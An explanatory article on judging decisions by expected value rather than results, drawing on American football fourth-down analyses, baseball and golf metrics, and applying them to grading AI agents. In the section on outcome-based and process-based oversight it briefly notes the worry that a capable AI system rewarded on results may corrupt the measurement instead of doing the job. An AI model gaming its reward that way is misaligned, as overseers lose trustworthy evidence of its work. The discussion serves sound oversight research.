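# Grading AI agents' decisions by expected value added, with lessons from sports analytics

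## Why decisions and results are graded separately

Grading by expected value added means judging a decision by how much it changed the expected result, regardless of what happened afterwards. Sports analysts developed the method for baseball, American football and other games in which good decisions often turn out badly. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now use it to grade AI agents, scoring individual steps of a long task by how much each one raises the chance of success. In both fields, a grade can be no better than the estimate of the expected result behind it.

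### A fourth down in Indianapolis

A famous case comes from American football. A team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to move it ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more. Otherwise, the other team takes over where the ball lies. On fourth down, a coach has three options. The team can "go for it" and use the last attempt to try to gain the remaining yards. If it is close enough, it can try a field goal, a kick between the posts that is worth three points but hands the ball over if it misses. Or it can punt, kicking the ball far downfield so that the opponents get it but start a long way from scoring. A touchdown, scored by taking the ball over the opponents' goal line, is worth six points, and a kick afterwards usually adds a seventh.

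In November 2009 the New England Patriots led the Indianapolis Colts 34–28 with 2:08 left to play. The Patriots had the ball on fourth down with two yards to gain, 28 yards from their own goal line. Almost any coach would have punted, but the Patriots' coach, Bill Belichick, tried for the two yards. The receiver juggled a short pass and went down just short, and the Colts took over and scored with 13 seconds left to win 35–34 (WBUR, 2009). The Ringer's *Go for It* (2019) quotes several harsh verdicts, including one from Rodney Harrison, who had played for Belichick and called it "the worst coaching decision I have ever seen Bill Belichick make". Belichick told reporters the next day that the call had given the team its best chance to win (Associated Press, *Sticking by his guns*, 2009).

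Brian Burke, a former Navy pilot who ran a football statistics website, did the sum. The New Republic's *Belichick Was Right* reprints it. Burke assumed that a first down would win the game for all practical purposes, and that a team gains two yards on fourth down 60 per cent of the time. From past games he put the Colts' chance of a touchdown at 53 per cent after a failed attempt and at 30 per cent after a typical punt. The Patriots' chances of winning were therefore:

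- going for it: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.53) = 0.79
- punting: 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

At those scoring rates, going for it was right if it worked more than about 43 per cent of the time. One objection was that the Colts, with Peyton Manning at quarterback, were much better than an average team. Burke replied that adjusting for this only strengthened the case for going for it. That is true if both of the Colts' scoring chances rise by a similar amount, because a team that punts always has to face Manning afterwards, while a team that goes for it faces him only 40 per cent of the time. If only the chance from the short distance rises, the case gets weaker, but that chance would have had to pass 75 per cent, with the other still at 30, before punting became the better choice. Coaches have since gone for it more often on fourth down, and George Mason University's *From punts to proof* (2024) partly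 credits Burke's column.

With Burke's figures, each choice can go with each result:

| | Patriots win | Patriots lose |
|---|---|---|
| Go for it | Good decision, good result (79 in 100) | Good decision, bad result (21 in 100) |
| Punt | Bad decision, good result (70 in 100) | Bad decision, bad result (30 in 100) |

A critic who graded by the result alone would condemn the better choice 21 times in 100 and approve the worse one 70 times in 100. The critic would eventually see the difference in the results, but would need about 190 games with each choice before the gap of nine percentage points was twice the size of a typical chance fluctuation (its standard error).

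### The terms

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. The value model is the fitted model that produces the estimates, and a *state* is everything about the current position that this model takes into account. In football, the state may include the score, clock, down and field position. For an AI agent, it is the task and the history so far. A *policy* is a rule or habit that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. "Always punt from your own 28" is a policy, and so is a coach's unwritten tendency. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one game or one run of an agent.

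The *state value*, V(s), is the expected final result if the team or agent follows a stated policy from state s onward. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the expected final result if it takes action a in state s and follows the stated policy after that. Burke's 0.79 and 0.70 are action values. The state value at that moment depends on the coach's policy. It is 0.70 for a coach who always punts there, and 0.745 for one who tosses a coin to choose between punting and going for it.

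Values come in different units. *Win probability* is a state value measured as the chance of winning the game. *Expected points* is a state value measured in points, usually the expected net points of the next score, with a minus sign if the opponents are the likelier scorers. Baseball has a close relative that counts runs to the end of the inning. In figures that Luu takes from the seasons around 2000, a team with nobody on base and nobody out scores 0.555 runs on average in the rest of the inning, and a team with a runner on first base and nobody out scores 0.953. A play that turns the first state into the second is worth about 0.4 runs. For much of a game points are a decent guide. With two minutes left in Indianapolis they were a poor one, since a field goal would have left the Colts three points behind, and so Burke worked in win probability. (Analysts get such numbers from records of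 past games.)

### How people grade

The anger at Belichick is weaker evidence of bad grading than it seems. Tedy Bruschi, another former Patriot, said that the decision would have enraged him more than the result, so some critics might have hated the call even if it had worked. Separating anger at the decision from anger at the result requires holding the decision fixed and changing only the result.

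*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether results affect how people judge decisions. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania read descriptions of medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 per cent of the people who have it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, which were separated in the questionnaire, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would have narrowed the gap. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether results ought to count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

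A bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision. Someone who does not know what the physician knew may reasonably take a death as a hint that the physician missed a warning. Baron and Hershey accept this, and also that results can teach a decision maker about the odds in a run of similar cases. So in another experiment they gave raters all the information the decision maker had. Forty people rated choices between a sure $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel, on a scale from 30 to −30. Taking the gamble was rated 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost. Declining it was rated 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. The ratings changed with the result even though nobody had staked any money.

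The 1988 study had only twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Even among the 44 people who said that results should not count, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96. Few participants shared that view. On a five-point scale of whether one should take the result into account, the average answer was above 4 in every group. Most of these participants, unlike the 1988 students, were therefore not breaking a rule they believed in when they let the result affect their ratings.

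Professionals with a lot at stake do much the same. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compared soccer shots that hit the post or crossbar, in order to isolate luck. Gauriot and Page report in The Conversation that 10,679 of these shots bounced away and 2,387 went in. They matched each scoring shot with non-scoring shots taken within 45 centimetres of the same spot, and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. Journalists still gave the scorers much higher ratings, and coaches gave them more time on the pitch in the next match. American Soccer Analysis' *Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?* found a similar effect. Players who scored from a big chance averaged 67 minutes in their next game, against 61 for those who missed. That comparison is looser, because scoring from a big chance takes some skill.

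*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) compared what NBA coaches did after narrow wins and after narrow losses. Teams that win by one point and teams that lose by one have nearly the same record over the five games before and the five games after, so the result is almost no evidence of how good a team is. Yet coaches were 17 per cent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to *The Blame Game*, Price's summary of more than 20,000 games in Behavioral Scientist. Coaches even reacted to opponents' free throws, which are unguarded shots whose accuracy they can hardly affect. When opponents made 80 per cent of them rather than 70 per cent, a change of line-up became about half a percentage point more likely. The effect is small, but a coach who graded only his own decisions would show none. *Replication* (Meier,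 Flepp and Franck, 2023) confirmed the jump in line-up changes between narrow wins and narrow losses, and a 2011 draft by Lefgren and colleagues had reported the same pattern among professional football coaches.

### Outcome-based and process-based oversight

An *AI agent* is an AI system that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running code, and observing the effect of each before choosing the next. Most current agents run on a large language model. One run can contain hundreds of steps and end in a single verdict, such as whether the finished program passes its tests. Whoever trains or checks the agent has to decide what to grade.

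Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun described two ways to oversee AI systems in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. *Outcome-based oversight* judges a system by its final results, while *process-based oversight* judges the steps it took, based on how they looked at the time. In one of their examples, the developers of an AI adviser on business decisions could train it on the returns that followed, which would teach it actions that look good in hindsight. They could instead train it to imitate actions that a well-equipped human supervisor approves in advance.

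Results are hard to dispute, and grading by them requires no theory of how to do the work well. Lionel Page, of the post-and-crossbar study, told the University of Technology Sydney (2019) that outcomes are "very observable", whereas processes are harder to assess. Economists therefore advise employers to reward results, even when luck contributed, to the extent that results signal performance. Stuhlmüller and Byun, who favour supervising the process, concede that training on outcomes has tended to win out in machine learning, where end-to-end systems replaced the structured ones that researchers first built for vision and language. There is also some theoretical support for using results. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a theorem showing that learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from graded steps. On that reading, any practical advantage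 of graded steps comes from the shortcomings of current training algorithms.

Results are noisy and arrive late. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that sorts insurance claims into routine and difficult ones. It may take months or years to learn which kind a claim was, and a careless decision may be labelled "correct" because the claim happened to cause no trouble. For some tasks, such as forecasting the long-term effects of a policy, no usable result ever arrives. Rewarding results also encourages gambling, as Page notes of financial traders, and cheating. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry most about cheating, because a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. Someone grading each step can object before the damage is done. Early evidence also suggested that grading steps improves performance.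 OpenAI found that rewarding the steps of mathematical solutions gave significantly better results than rewarding final answers, even when performance was measured by final answers.

But a step's grade depends on who judges it. Harrison and Bruschi had played professional football, yet by Burke's figures they misjudged the step. Baseball teams similarly misjudged the sacrifice bunt, in which a batter accepts an out to move a runner forward. The play loses about 0.027 runs on average, by Luu's estimate, and statisticians had said for decades that teams overused it. Teams still made 1,604 of these bunts in 1999 and 1,667 in 2011, before the number fell to 925 in 2017. Experienced judges had kept approving of the play, and the results of single games were too noisy for them to see the loss.

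Expected value added falls between the two kinds of oversight. Stuhlmüller and Byun allow for such mixtures. Their business adviser could imitate choices that look good to people beforehand, and choose among them by predicted long-term returns. Burke's calculation is a similar mixture. It grades the decision on what Belichick could have known at the time, but the 60, 53 and 30 per cent all come from the results of other games. Pooling many past results removes most of the luck in any one of them, but it also makes the grade depend on how closely those games resembled this one, which was the real issue in the argument about Peyton Manning.

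## How sports analysts put a value on a game situation

Analysts use records of past games to estimate the value of a game state in one of three ways. They average what happened after identical states, calculate each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, or fit a statistical model to the game results.

### Averaging identical states

The simplest method, averaging past results, suits baseball because the game can be divided into a small number of states. Runners can occupy the bases in eight ways, with nobody out, one out or two out, which makes 24 states. George Lindsey, a defence consultant in Canada, valued all of them in *An Investigation of Strategies in Baseball* (1963). His father recorded more than 6,000 half-innings (a half-inning is one team's turn at bat) during the 1959 and 1960 seasons, according to Albert's *Beyond Runs Expectancy*. For each state, Lindsey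 calculated the average number of runs that the team scored from that point to the end of the half-inning.

*Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation* (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023) reprints his table. A team with a runner on first base and nobody out went on to score 0.813 runs on average, and a team with a runner on second and one out scored 0.671. A successful sacrifice bunt moves a team from the first situation to the second, so it lowers expected runs by about 0.14, well above the 0.027 that Luu estimated for the average bunt. It did not help a team that needed only one run either, since the chance of scoring at all was 39.6 per cent before such a bunt and 39.0 per cent after it.

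A table like this requires no assumptions about how runs are scored, and anyone with the records can check it by counting. But its estimates are less precise for rare states. Every inning begins with the bases empty and nobody out, so Lindsey had 6,561 cases of that state and a standard error of 0.012 runs. He had only 92 cases of bases loaded with nobody out, and his estimate of 2.22 runs had a standard error of 0.20. Adding the batter or the ballpark to the state would split those 92 cases further. Without them, the values describe what Lindsey called a "mythical situation", in which every player is average, and he trusted a shrewd manager to make the adjustments. Later analysts found, for example, that bunting makes more sense when the batter is a very weak hitter. The values also go out of date. Teams averaged 0.461 runs per inning in Lindsey's data and 0.555, a fifth more, in Luu's figures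 from around 2000.

American football has too many game states to value each one separately. Four downs, 99 yard lines and ten distances to a first down make nearly 4,000 combinations, even without the score or the clock. Virgil Carter, a quarterback for the Cincinnati Bengals, and Robert Machol, who taught at Northwestern University, pooled roughly similar states in *Operations Research on Football* (1971). Carter's wife Judy coded 53 variables for each of 8,373 plays from the first half of the 1969 season (Sports Illustrated, *handy pair of brainy bengals*, 1972). According to Slate, Carter took the 2,852 first-down plays and noted which team scored next and how many points it got. He and Machol then divided the field into ten-yard strips and averaged the next score within each.

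A first down near a team's own 5-yard line was worth −1.25 points, which means that the defending team was more likely to score next. Near the opponents' 5 it was worth 6.04. Dividing the field into ten strips is crude, but it gave each average a few hundred plays. A less obvious fault is that the count stops at the next score. The team that scores has to kick the ball to its opponents, and Carter and Machol gave the opponents' chance to score after that kick a value of zero.

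### Tying each state to the next

A recursive method defines a state's value through the state that comes after it. The best-known example is by David Romer, an economist at Berkeley, who wanted to test the assumption that competition forces firms to make good decisions. The assumption seemed likely to hold for football coaches, because they earned about $3 million a year, more than a fifth of them left their jobs each year, and they repeatedly faced the same fourth-down choice in full view of their rivals.

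Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used play-by-play records of 732 games from the 1998, 1999 and 2000 seasons. He reduced the game to 101 situations: a first down on each of the 99 yard lines, an ordinary kickoff, and the kick that follows a safety (a rare two-point score by the defence). The value of a situation, V, is the number of points by which the team with the ball can expect to outscore its opponents from then on, if both teams are average. For situation i the equation is

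V(i) = E[P + B × V(next)]

Here E is the average over everything that may happen. P is the net number of points the team scores before the next situation. B is 1 if the team has the ball in that next situation and −1 if the opponents have it, because a situation's value to one team is the negative of its value to the other. Reinforcement learning relies on equations of the same form, called Bellman equations after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Romer titled an earlier version of his paper "It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?"

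The equation looks circular, since every value depends on other unknown values. One way to solve it is to set all 101 values to zero, then, for each situation, average the points scored plus the assumed value of whatever came next. The first pass counts only the points scored before the next situation. The calculation is then repeated with the new values, which includes points from further ahead each time, until the values stop changing. Romer used a regression method that gives exactly the same answer. He also required the values to change smoothly along the field, because the raw estimates were so noisy that a first down often seemed to lose value as a team moved closer to scoring.

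| Situation | Value to the team with the ball (points) |
|---|---|
| First down on its own 1-yard line | −1.6 |
| First down on its own 15 | 0 |
| Receiving a kickoff | 0.6 |
| First down on the opponents' 41 | 2.4 |
| First down on the opponents' 1 | 5.55 |

Receiving the kickoff after a score is worth 0.6 points to the opponents, so a field goal is worth a net 2.4 points and a touchdown 6.4. This partly explains why Romer's value at the opponents' 1-yard line is lower than the value Carter and Machol found near the 5-yard line.

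Recursion uses data efficiently because it values each play by the situation that follows, so luck later in the game does not add noise. But the list of states must include everything that affects what happens next, and an error in one state's value spreads to every state that leads to it. Romer's states leave out the score and the clock, so he used only the 11,112 situations from first quarters, when a point is worth about the same to either team and the half is not about to end. He wrote that adding score and time would complicate the analysis enormously.

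### Fourth down at the 2-yard line

A team facing fourth down two yards from the opponents' goal line, early in a game, can kick a field goal or try for a touchdown. The field goal is practically certain to bring three points. The touchdown try works about three times in seven and brings seven points, so it also averages about three. To see which choice is better, an analyst has to count field position as well as points.

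The opponents start from very different places, however. After either kind of score they receive a kickoff. After a failed try they have the ball about two yards from their own goal line, which is worth roughly −1.5 points to them and so 1.5 to the team that has just failed. With these included, the values are:

- field goal: 3 − 0.6 = 2.4
- try for a touchdown: 3/7 × (7 − 0.6) + 4/7 × 1.5 ≈ 3.6

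Romer's own estimate for trying for the touchdown is about 3.7 points. He estimates that a point in the first quarter adds about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of winning, so the try adds about three percentage points, which is a lot for one play. Trying would be the better choice as long as it worked more than 18 per cent of the time. Teams in his sample faced this position nine times and kicked a field goal every time.

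To cover the rest of the field, Romer valued kicking from the results of 2,560 actual kicks. Teams had gone for it only 118 times, too few to learn from, so he took 4,733 third-down plays and worked out what they would have been worth on fourth down. In a team's own half, going for it was better on average with less than about four yards to gain. That threshold rose to almost ten yards around the opponents' 33, which is too far out for a reliable field goal and too close for a useful punt. But coaches kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average, and went for it on only nine of the 1,604 where kicking was better.

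Each missed chance was worth only 0.35 points, and Romer guessed that better choices throughout the game would bring a team slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. A later analysis by Yam and Lopez, which Baumer and colleagues summarise, used win probability instead of points and found a similar gain of 0.4 wins a season. But Lopez has also argued that rounded records of the yards to gain make coaches look more timid than they are.

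One defence of the coaches that Romer considered is that a cautious coach may reasonably prefer a sure three points to a gamble on seven. But a coach's aim is to win, so this caution makes sense only if a touchdown adds less than seven-thirds as much to the chance of winning as a field goal does. Teams change their tactics late in a game to suit the score, so Romer didn't use real final scores to test this. He built 26,718 artificial ones by adding together the half-time scores of pairs of games with similar favourites. Three extra points raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points and seven raised it by 16.2, or 2.4 times as much, so a touchdown was worth slightly more than its points suggest. Teams that were behind were also too cautious, though they should have welcomed risk. Over 3,065 fourth downs by such teams, the first-quarter analysis favoured going for it 1,147 times,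 but teams went for it only 596 times in all.

Another defence is momentum, the idea that a failed fourth down might demoralise a team and hurt it by more than the lost ground. Romer compared what happened after 636 very bad plays of all kinds and 628 touchdowns with what his values predicted. He found no reliable difference, and right after a very bad play the team that had lost the ball did slightly better than expected. This test could have missed a small effect specific to failed fourth downs, but only a large one would matter at the 2-yard line, where teams need an 18 per cent chance of success to justify going for it and have about 45 per cent.

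Coaches also know things the averages leave out, such as an injury or a strong wind, and Romer accepted that no coach should follow his numbers mechanically. But if such knowledge explained all those kicks, the few fourth-down attempts coaches did make should have gone unusually well. The 1,338 attempts he checked, from all four quarters except the last two minutes of each half, turned out almost exactly as his third-down figures predicted.

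The remaining explanations were that coaches disliked risking a visible drop in their chances of winning, or that they were trying to win but misjudged how to do it. Romer pointed out that only misjudgement would fade as data and analysis spread. Coaches have since become bolder, which favours the second explanation, though they could also have done so because fans and owners became more forgiving.

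### Fitting a model to results

Late in a game, the score and the time remaining matter too much to leave out, so analysts usually estimate the chance of winning with a statistical model fitted to wins and losses. Burke's own method was close to simple averaging. He sorted past plays into bins by score, time and field position, calculated the share of games won in each bin, and smoothed the results to cover gaps. Lock and Nettleton (2014), in *Using random forests to estimate win probability before each play*, used random forests, which derive the bins from the data.

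Lock and Nettleton used 430,168 plays from the 2001 to 2011 seasons, with ten variables for each play. These included the score, the seconds remaining, the down, the timeouts left and the point spread, which is the margin by which bookmakers expected the favourite to win. Their method builds a decision tree by splitting the plays in two at the cut-off that best separates wins from losses, such as a lead of more than three points. It then splits each group again, and stops when a group has fewer than 200 plays. To estimate the chance of winning from a new play, the method follows the tree to the group that matches the play and takes the share of plays in that group that came from wins. A single tree gives erratic estimates, so Lock and Nettleton averaged 500 trees. Each tree used a different random sample of plays and could consider only two randomly chosen variables at each split.

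Ben Baldwin's models for nflfastR, a free football data package, also use trees but grow them in sequence, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The same technique can produce expected points, using an approach Baldwin took from *nflWAR* (Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz, 2018). *nflWAR* estimates the probability of each of seven possible next events: a touchdown, field goal or safety for either team, or no further score in the half. It then multiplies each probability by the event's points and adds up the results.

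A fitted model can take in many variables and find combinations that no analyst thought of, such as a timeout mattering only when the game is close and nearly over. But it has no built-in knowledge of football, so Baldwin (2020), in *nflfastR EP, WP, CP xYAC, and xPass models*, had to add constraints to one version, for example that a bigger lead may never lower a team's chance of winning. Lock and Nettleton's forest never gives a team more than an 80 per cent chance before kickoff, however one-sided the match, because it groups extreme point spreads together. A fitted model also reflects whatever teams were trying to do at the time. A team that is far ahead runs down the clock instead of trying to score, so its plays are poor evidence of what field position is worth in a close game, and Yurko and colleagues give such plays less weight. Every play in a game also shares the same winner, so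 the data contain far fewer independent results than plays, a difficulty that Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) examine in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*.

### Checking a value that nobody can observe

Late in the Super Bowl of the 2012 season, Lock and Nettleton's model gave the San Francisco 49ers a 48 per cent chance of winning, and nine plays later they had lost. The loss does not show that the estimate was wrong, and no record contains the true figure. Analysts can only test many estimates together, on games that were not used to fit the model. Baldwin leaves out one season, fits the model to all the others, compares its estimates with what happened in the missing season, and repeats this for every season. Leaving out scattered plays instead would make the test too easy, because the model would have been fitted to other plays from the same drives and games.

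The commonest test is *calibration*. Among all the plays where a model gives the team with the ball a 75 per cent chance, that team should go on to win about 75 per cent of the time. Analysts sort the estimates into bins five percentage points wide and compare each bin's estimate with the actual share of wins. Yurko and colleagues sum up the gaps in one number, the calibration error:

calibration error = Σ (share of plays in the bin) × |estimated probability − observed frequency|

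For expected points, they do this for each of the seven scoring events and average the results. Their model's error was about 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. Using more seasons, Baldwin measured an error of 0.017 for their model and 0.006 for his own. For win probability, the errors were 0.040 for their model and 0.0055 for his. Lock and Nettleton instead report a correlation of 0.998 between estimates and results in their test season. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the correlation could be just as high for a model whose estimates were all too extreme.

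A model that gave the team with the ball a 50 per cent chance of winning on every play would be close to perfectly calibrated, but useless. Analysts therefore also measure *predictive loss*, which penalises each estimate by its distance from the result. One version squares the difference between the estimated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Lock and Nettleton's model scored 0.201 in the first quarter and 0.107 in the fourth. Most of that improvement comes from games becoming easier to predict, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing two models on the same plays. Another version, log loss, takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.69.

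Baldwin's two win-probability models show that the tests can rank models differently. Adding the point spread cut the log loss from 0.52 to 0.44 and the share of games predicted wrongly from 27 to 23 per cent, but the calibration error rose slightly, from 0.0055 to 0.0066. Both models are right on average, but the one without the spread gives a strong team and a weak team the same chance in the same position. Grading a decision with that model would mean using a typical team's odds, which is what Burke's critics complained about in the case of the Colts.

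Analysts can also test whether the numbers predict later results. They often add up the values of a player's or team's actions to get a rating. If the rating measures skill, it should be similar in two halves of a season and help to forecast future matches. Soccer analysts value shots by their chance of going in partly because the totals are steadier than goals, which are rare and depend heavily on luck. A steady rating may still not measure skill, since one that merely reflected the quality of a player's team-mates would be steady too. For whole games, at least, analysts can also compare their numbers with betting odds. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (Nathaniel, 2026), a review of nearly 700 papers, notes that researchers regard betting odds as one of the best sources for true probabilities.

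Common situations dominate all these tests. Baldwin's estimates for safeties by the defending team differ from the observed frequencies at some points, but those points rest on 10 to 50 plays out of about 750,000, so they hardly affect the overall error. Choices that coaches seldom make have the same problem. Even very accurate predictions of punt results don't show whether a model is right about going for it, which is why Romer had to use evidence from third downs.

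## Three measures of the value a choice adds

An analyst who has a value for every state can measure how much a choice added in three ways, which can give different results for the same play. *Realised change* is the value after the play minus the value before it, V(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the state the play leads to. *Advantage*, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the choice is than the policy's average choice in that state. *Regret* is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action chosen, so the best choice has zero regret. Realised change depends on how the play turned out, but an analyst can calculate advantage and regret before the outcome is known because they depend only on the choice.

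### A fourth-and-3 in Frankfurt

In November 2023, the Patriots were behind the Colts 7–3 with 8:41 left in the third quarter. They had fourth down with three yards to gain, 17 yards from the Colts' goal line. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, have some humility*, estimated the Patriots' chance of winning after each choice.

They began with the likelihood of each result. For the chance of gaining three yards, they used a model of past third and fourth downs that allows for the distance and the relative strength of the two teams. For the chance of making the kick, they used a model of 15,472 past field goals that allows for the distance and the kicker. A win-probability model for first downs then gave the Patriots' chance of winning after each result. The action value of a choice is the average of those chances, weighted by how likely each result is:

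- going for it: 0.48 × 49.9 + 0.52 × 32.5 ≈ 40.8 per cent
- field goal: 0.90 × 40.6 + 0.10 × 32.0 ≈ 39.7 per cent
- punt: 32.0 per cent

Even a successful kick was not worth much, because it would have left the Patriots a point behind with the Colts about to receive the ball.

The state value also requires a policy. Brill and colleagues modelled what coaches usually do, and in this position a typical coach kicks a field goal 85 per cent of the time, goes for it 15 per cent of the time and practically never punts. So V(s) is 0.15 × 40.8 + 0.85 × 39.7, or about 39.9 per cent. All three measures follow from these numbers, here in percentage points:

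| Choice and result | Chance of winning afterwards | Realised change | Advantage | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it, succeed | 49.9 | +10.0 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Go for it, fail | 32.5 | −7.4 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Field goal, made | 40.6 | +0.7 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Field goal, missed | 32.0 | −7.9 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Typical punt | 32.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | 8.8 |

Going for it was the best choice, with an advantage of 0.9 points and no regret, but when the attempt fails, the realised change is −7.4. A critic who graded by realised change would fault going for it 52 times in 100 and approve the field goal 90 times in 100. The critic would also grade a missed field goal and a typical punt the same, at −7.9, although nearly all the loss comes from the miss itself in the first case and from the coach's choice to punt in the second.

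Belichick, then the Patriots' coach, chose the field goal. The kick went wide right, according to the NFL's *Indianapolis Colts at New England Patriots* (2023), and the Patriots lost 10–6. The best estimate is that going for it would have been 1.1 points better, but the 90 per cent interval for that gain runs from −4 to +5, so kicking may have been the better choice.

Advantage compares a choice with the average under the typical policy, while regret compares it with the best option. Advantage therefore depends on what other coaches do. If coaches went for it half the time in this position, V(s) would rise to 40.25 and the advantage of going for it would fall from 0.9 to 0.55, though the choice would be just as good as before. A coach who follows the typical policy has an average advantage of zero, but his average regret is 0.9 points because he usually kicks. Regret can be used to find a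 mistake that everyone makes, but it requires a good estimate for every option, including those that coaches seldom choose.

### Separating choice from luck

Adding and subtracting Q(s,a) splits the realised change into two parts:

V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + [V(s′) − Q(s,a)]

The first bracket is the advantage, which is the part due to the choice. The second is the luck term, though it includes more than luck: it covers everything that happens between the choice and the next state, such as the throw, the catch, the defenders' reactions and the wind. For a failed attempt in Frankfurt the advantage is 0.9 and the luck term is −8.3, which together make −7.4. For a successful one they are 0.9 and 9.1. (When values are in points, any points scored on the play count as part of V(s′).)

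For a given action a, the luck term averages zero, because Q(s,a) is defined as the average of V(s′) over everything that may follow a. Here the average is 0.48 × 9.1 − 0.52 × 8.3, which is zero apart from rounding. An action's average realised change therefore equals its advantage.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives the same split for AI agents. It treats chance as an imaginary player, called nature, that picks the next state after the agent acts. The luck term is then nature's advantage. In the paper's example, two people choose lottery numbers and one wins a million dollars. Both choices had the same expected value, so the difference in results is entirely luck. If an action always leads to the same next state, the luck term is zero.

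Averaging works, but it takes many plays. In Frankfurt, the luck term has a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points for going for it and 2.6 for a field goal. An analyst comparing average realised changes would need about 270 plays of each kind before the 1.1-point gap was twice its standard error. Comparing wins and losses would take about 16,000 games of each kind. Realised change needs a much smaller sample because it includes the luck of the play but not of the rest of the game.

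### Adding up a whole game

Over a whole game, the realised changes add up to the result minus the starting value:

[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [result − V(sₙ)] = result − V(s₀)

When the changes over a game are added up, every value between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If both teams start with a 50 per cent chance, the winners' changes always total +0.5 and the losers' −0.5, as FanGraphs, a baseball statistics site, points out. A team that chose well and a team that chose badly but got lucky have the same total if both won. Realised change shows which plays produced the result, but its total for a game contains no information beyond the result.

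The split into choice and luck gets around this. Pan and Schölkopf show that

result = V(s₀) + sum of advantages + sum of luck terms

From one team's point of view, the luck terms include whatever its opponents did. An analyst can grade all of a team's decisions in a game by adding up the advantages, or by subtracting estimates of the luck terms from the result, as poker researchers do with players' winnings.

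Errors in the value model cancel in the same way, except for an error in the starting value. Suppose the model overrates the Patriots' position after a failed attempt by three points. The failed attempt then gets −4.4 instead of −7.4, and the next play, with the Patriots defending, gets three points less than it should. The total for the game is unaffected, but the offence's total is three points too high and the defence's is three points too low.

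Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Researchers often have no model of Q, so they estimate the advantage from the realised change, which they call the temporal-difference error. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that this estimate is right on average if V is correct but generally biased otherwise. The paper therefore blends the change over one step with the changes over two steps, three steps and so on. A longer span relies less on the value model, because the values in between cancel, but it includes more luck from later steps. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance. At 0 the estimate is the one-step change, and at 1 it is the final result minus the value of the current state.

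### Metrics that grade the result of a play

The best-known metrics in sports analytics are realised changes. In American football, Yurko and colleagues define *expected points added* as the expected points after a play minus the expected points before it, and *win probability added* as the same difference in the chance of winning. Both improve on counting yards, because a three-yard gain is worth more with two yards to go, when it earns a first down, than with seven to go, when it doesn't. Both also account for what a team had already achieved. By Romer's values, a team with a first down on its opponents' 1-yard line can already expect 5.55 points, so a touchdown, worth 6.4 after allowing for the kickoff, adds only 0.85.

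These metrics grade plays, so an analyst who wants to grade a player has to divide the credit for each play. Football has 22 players on the field, and Yurko and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate how much each passer, runner and receiver contributed, given the quality of team-mates and opponents. Baseball's cruder rule gives the batter the whole change in win probability and the pitcher the same amount with the opposite sign, so fielders' mistakes lower their pitcher's score.

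MLB's *Win Probability Added (WPA)* gives an example from May 2015. Josh Donaldson came to bat for the Toronto Blue Jays in the last inning with his team two runs behind, runners on second and third and nobody out. The Blue Jays had a 43 per cent chance of winning. He hit a game-winning home run, so his win probability added was 0.57. The same hit with his team nine runs ahead would have added almost nothing. FanGraphs therefore warns that the metric measures how important a performance was, not how good. A batter who often comes up late in close games has more chances to build a large total, and players with high totals in one season do not reliably repeat them in the next.

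Golf's version is *strokes gained*, which the PGA Tour adopted for putting in 2011. Broadie (2012), in *Assessing Golfer Performance on the PGA TOUR*, starts from a benchmark J, the average number of strokes that a tour professional needs to finish the hole from a given distance and type of ground. For each shot,

strokes gained = J(before) − J(after) − 1

The order is reversed because fewer strokes are better, and the 1 is the stroke just played. Broadie compares two golfers on a hole that takes professionals 3.2 strokes on average:

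| | First shot | Second shot | Third shot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golfer A | +0.4 (onto the green, 16 feet from the hole) | −0.2 (putt stops an inch short) | 0 (tap-in) | +0.2 |
| Golfer B | −0.4 (misses the green) | +0.5 (from the rough to within four feet) | +0.1 (makes the putt) | +0.2 |

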